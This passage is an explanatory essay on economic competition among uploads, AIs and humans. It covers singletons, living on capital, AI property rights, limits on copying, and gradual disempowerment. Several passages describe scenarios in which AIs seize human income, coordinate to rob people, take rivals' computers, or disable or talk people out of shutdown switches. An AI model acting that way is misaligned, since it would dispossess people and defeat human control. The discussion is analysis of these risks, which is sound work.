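Nick Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), on which Shulman draws, describes two ways competition like this could end. In one, minds hand over more and more of their functions to specialised modules, much as Moravec expected, until nobody conscious is left to benefit from the economy. In the other, minds remain conscious but spend their lives on repetitive work, because play, humour, friendship and art no longer help anyone compete. We can't assume that evolution will preserve these things, because it produced them under conditions in which they helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, and those conditions could change.

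Bostrom's remedy is a body that could set rules for everyone, such as a world government, and so change which kinds of mind succeed. He calls such a body a singleton and thinks that in some circumstances only a singleton would work, because any group that restrained itself would lose ground to groups that didn't.

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi sees more ways to avoid this outcome. He uses the term "evolutionary future" for a world that competition has pushed in a direction almost nobody would have chosen, and he gives the rise of agriculture as a past example of such a change. A world government could prevent an evolutionary future, but so could strong cooperation between many powers, or a strong advantage for defenders. With that advantage, a society could survive despite being less efficient than others, because they couldn't conquer it.

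Countries would find it hard to maintain separate bans on self-sacrificing copies. Shulman warns that if one country allowed them and its economy doubled every few weeks, others might drop their bans to avoid falling behind. But superorganisms might also make treaties easier to enforce. Two countries that distrusted each other could staff an inspection team with copies from both sides and regularly reset the copies to an earlier state so they couldn't carry secrets home. Bostrom and Shulman also discuss "treaty bots", AIs that the parties would build to enforce an agreement. These could fail if one side hid a flaw that the other couldn't find.

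For coordination to last, the rules have to bind everyone who could gain from breaking them and take effect before rival groups spread too far into space to police. The enforcers also have to remain decent. Shulman points out that a police force of identical, unchanging copies could protect a liberal constitution or a permanent dictatorship equally well.

### Living on capital

Hanson's answer to falling wages is to own assets. Copying would make each upload's work cheap but increase total wealth, and much of the gain could go to people who owned computers, land, companies or loans to uploads. A living person with a broad mix of these assets could "stop working, yet get richer and richer".

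How a person fares depends heavily on what they already own. Suppose a person's future wages are worth $800,000 today and their investments are worth $200,000. If uploads make the wages worthless, the investments have to grow fivefold before the person breaks even. Someone with no investments gets nothing from this growth. Hanson therefore wanted people to be able to sell part of their future wages in advance in exchange for shares in a fund. His plan also relies on uploads repaying their loans, and on laws that let investors lend to them. If politicians felt they had to act, he preferred a tax on uploads to a ban, with the proceeds going to the people who lost out. He admitted that, if each copy is counted separately, this would tax the poor to pay the relatively rich.

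Even a successful investor may own a shrinking share of total wealth. Someone who earns 5 percent a year and spends a fifth of those earnings gets 4 percent richer each year, while a mind that reinvests everything gets 5 percent richer. These are the growth rates of the two populations above, so after 500 years the investor's descendants would be immensely rich but own less than 1 percent of the two fortunes combined. Hanson described people in this position as leaving a "rich but marginalized lineage".

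*Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* argues that ordinary investors wouldn't keep up with average returns. Landowners entered the Industrial Revolution with most of society's capital and control of its politics, yet newcomers who built factories and railways soon overtook them. In a transformed economy, the fastest-growing companies are often too new for an ordinary fund to buy, and some grow from a small loan without needing outside investors. Readers replied that heirs of the European nobility are still very rich on average, and that some aristocrats became industrialists. These replies are largely about keeping a comfortable life, while the essay is mainly about keeping power, so both may be right.

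Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?*, a response to Hanson's *The Age of Em*, objects that very intelligent uploads should be able to find a way to take all of living people's income, and that those people would then die out unless the uploads chose to support them. The article doesn't explain how the uploads would do it. They could steal the income, but faster minds could also make better bargains. An investor who earns 5 percent a year, spends 3 percent and loses another 3 percent to bad deals loses 1 percent of their wealth each year, and half of it in about 70 years.

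Hanson thought uploads would be unlikely to band together to rob or kill humans if they lived, worked and traded with everyone else. He argued that groups within a society rarely do this to one another, even when they could. If short people killed all the tall people tonight, for example, they would have to wonder who would be next. Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, applies the same reasoning to AIs that earn wages and own property. Property in Alaska is worth about $1 trillion, and the other 49 states could easily take it. Assadi thinks they don't mainly because nobody would feel that their own property was safe afterwards.

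In the AXRP interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), the host, Daniel Filan, objects to this argument that AIs might distinguish between those who do useful work and those who don't, so a working AI needn't feel threatened when idle humans lose their property. Assadi answers that each generation of AIs will expect newer ones to make it obsolete, and will want the obsolete to keep what they own. Perhaps AIs could avoid obsolescence by upgrading themselves forever, but Assadi asks why humans couldn't do the same, including as emulations. Filan replies that engineers can design AIs to be easy to upgrade, whereas even an uploaded brain keeps its evolved design. If he is right, uploads could become permanently idle while AIs did not, and the AIs would have less reason to protect the uploads.

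Filan also points out that digital minds could gain more from theft than people do, because a mind that seized a rival's computers could fill them with copies of itself. Assadi replies that the rival could threaten to destroy the computers first. Neither claims to know which side would have the advantage.

Assadi accepts that the defence fails if a single AI becomes so powerful that it needs nobody else, or if AIs coordinate so well that they can rob people without starting to distrust each other. It is also weaker if a powerful society of AIs meets humans suddenly, without having developed under the same laws. His example is nineteenth-century Tasmania, where European colonists killed or removed a people they shared no legal system with.

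Salib and Goldstein (2026) also want AIs to be able to make contracts and own property. They argue that current law gives humans and AIs each a reason to disempower or destroy the other, even though the conflict would harm both. According to Assadi, their proposal assumes that AIs will still want to hire people. His own proposal doesn't, which makes it more relevant to human minds that have already lost the competition.

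Capital can protect living people for long only if property also becomes much safer than it has been historically. Bostrom and Shulman note that if wars, revolutions and seizures of property kept happening at their usual rate but on a digital timescale, a person would have to live through an implausible number of them. If a country normally has one such upheaval per century and society moved five times as fast, there would be one every 20 years, or four in an 80-year life.

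### Sharing income and votes with minds that copy themselves

People without investments would need public support, which copying could also undermine. Suppose a country pays each of its 10 million people a basic income of $20,000 a year, or $200 billion in total. If 990 million digital minds became entitled to equal shares, the same budget would provide only $200 each. That might cover the cost of running a very cheap digital mind, but a living person would starve on it. If the digital minds could also vote, living people would have only 1 percent of the votes.

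In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) conclude that societies would have to limit copying, treat digital minds less equally, or do some of both. Anyone who wanted to create a mind might first have to post a bond large enough to support it, or obtain one of a fixed number of permits. People who copied themselves might have to share their voting power with their copies. To check that such rules aren't prejudice, Shulman and Bostrom ask whether we would accept them for humans, since countries would probably also restrict reproduction if people could turn garden waste into a baby every few minutes.

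Limits on copying would also protect uploads from each other, because in Hanson's model wages fall only while copying is unrestricted. The limits would protect uploads much less if they didn't also apply to AIs that could do the same work. Enforcing them would require knowing what was running on privately owned computers. Bostrom and Shulman accept this, and suggest digital inspectors that would report any crimes they found and then forget everything else they had seen.

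The majority would also have to keep supporting the rules. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to preserve human rights and property. They recognise that engineering someone's consent is questionable, although parents and schools also try to pass on respect for existing institutions.

Humans might not need a large share of resources. Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise in which 99.99 percent of resources go to digital minds that get far more well-being out of them than people do, and 0.01 percent go to humans. Humans would then have a small part of an astronomically rich economy, but that economy would have to be 10,000 times larger than today's before their part equalled all of today's output. That would take about 190 years at 5 percent annual growth, so humans who accepted the compromise too early would be very poor.

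It is also unclear whether uploaded humans would count as humans or as digital minds in the bargain. Shulman and Bostrom hold that two minds with the same functions and experiences have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. On that view, a faithful upload would have the same claim as a living person, and so would each of its copies, even if there were a million. A protected share for humanity could last only if the rules settled how many of those copies could claim part of it.

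### Losing influence gradually

People could also lose their influence without anyone seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well largely because they need people to function. About 60 percent of American economic output pays for labour. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can strike, rebel or refuse orders. If AI does all this work better, companies and countries that keep people in charge will lose ground to those that don't. The institutions that remain will have less reason to provide what people want.

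Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative and absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever while most economic activity serves purposes that have nothing to do with them. They compare this to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which are in some ways more vibrant than ever but marginal within modern states. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, for example because AIs outbid them for land and energy.

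If people lose their wages, a government can tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but this may only replace one problem with another, because people would then depend on a government that no longer depends on their taxes. States that live on oil revenue already tend to be less answerable to their citizens. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* similarly argues that labour-replacing AI reduces the incentive to care about people and entrenches those who already have power. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process.

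Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, think this view may be too fatalistic. Every developed country already supports many people whose labour it doesn't value highly, especially the elderly, which is evidence that such support can be stable. But most taxpayers have older relatives and expect to grow old themselves. The owners of machines would have weaker ties to people without work, and AIs that owned themselves might have none.

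Trammell and Ho compare ways of sharing the wealth by how much control they give people. A basic income provides money but very little control over the machines that earn it. A state investment fund adds a say in how companies are run, though only through the government. Citizens who own shares themselves can vote and collect dividends wherever the company moves. The most extreme option gives each citizen a switch that can shut down some of the machines, which would restore something like the power to strike. Trammell and Ho offer it mainly as an illustration and warn that building ways to destroy critical infrastructure could be immensely risky. The switches would also protect people only as long as people understood when to use them and faster minds couldn't disable them or persuade people to give them up.
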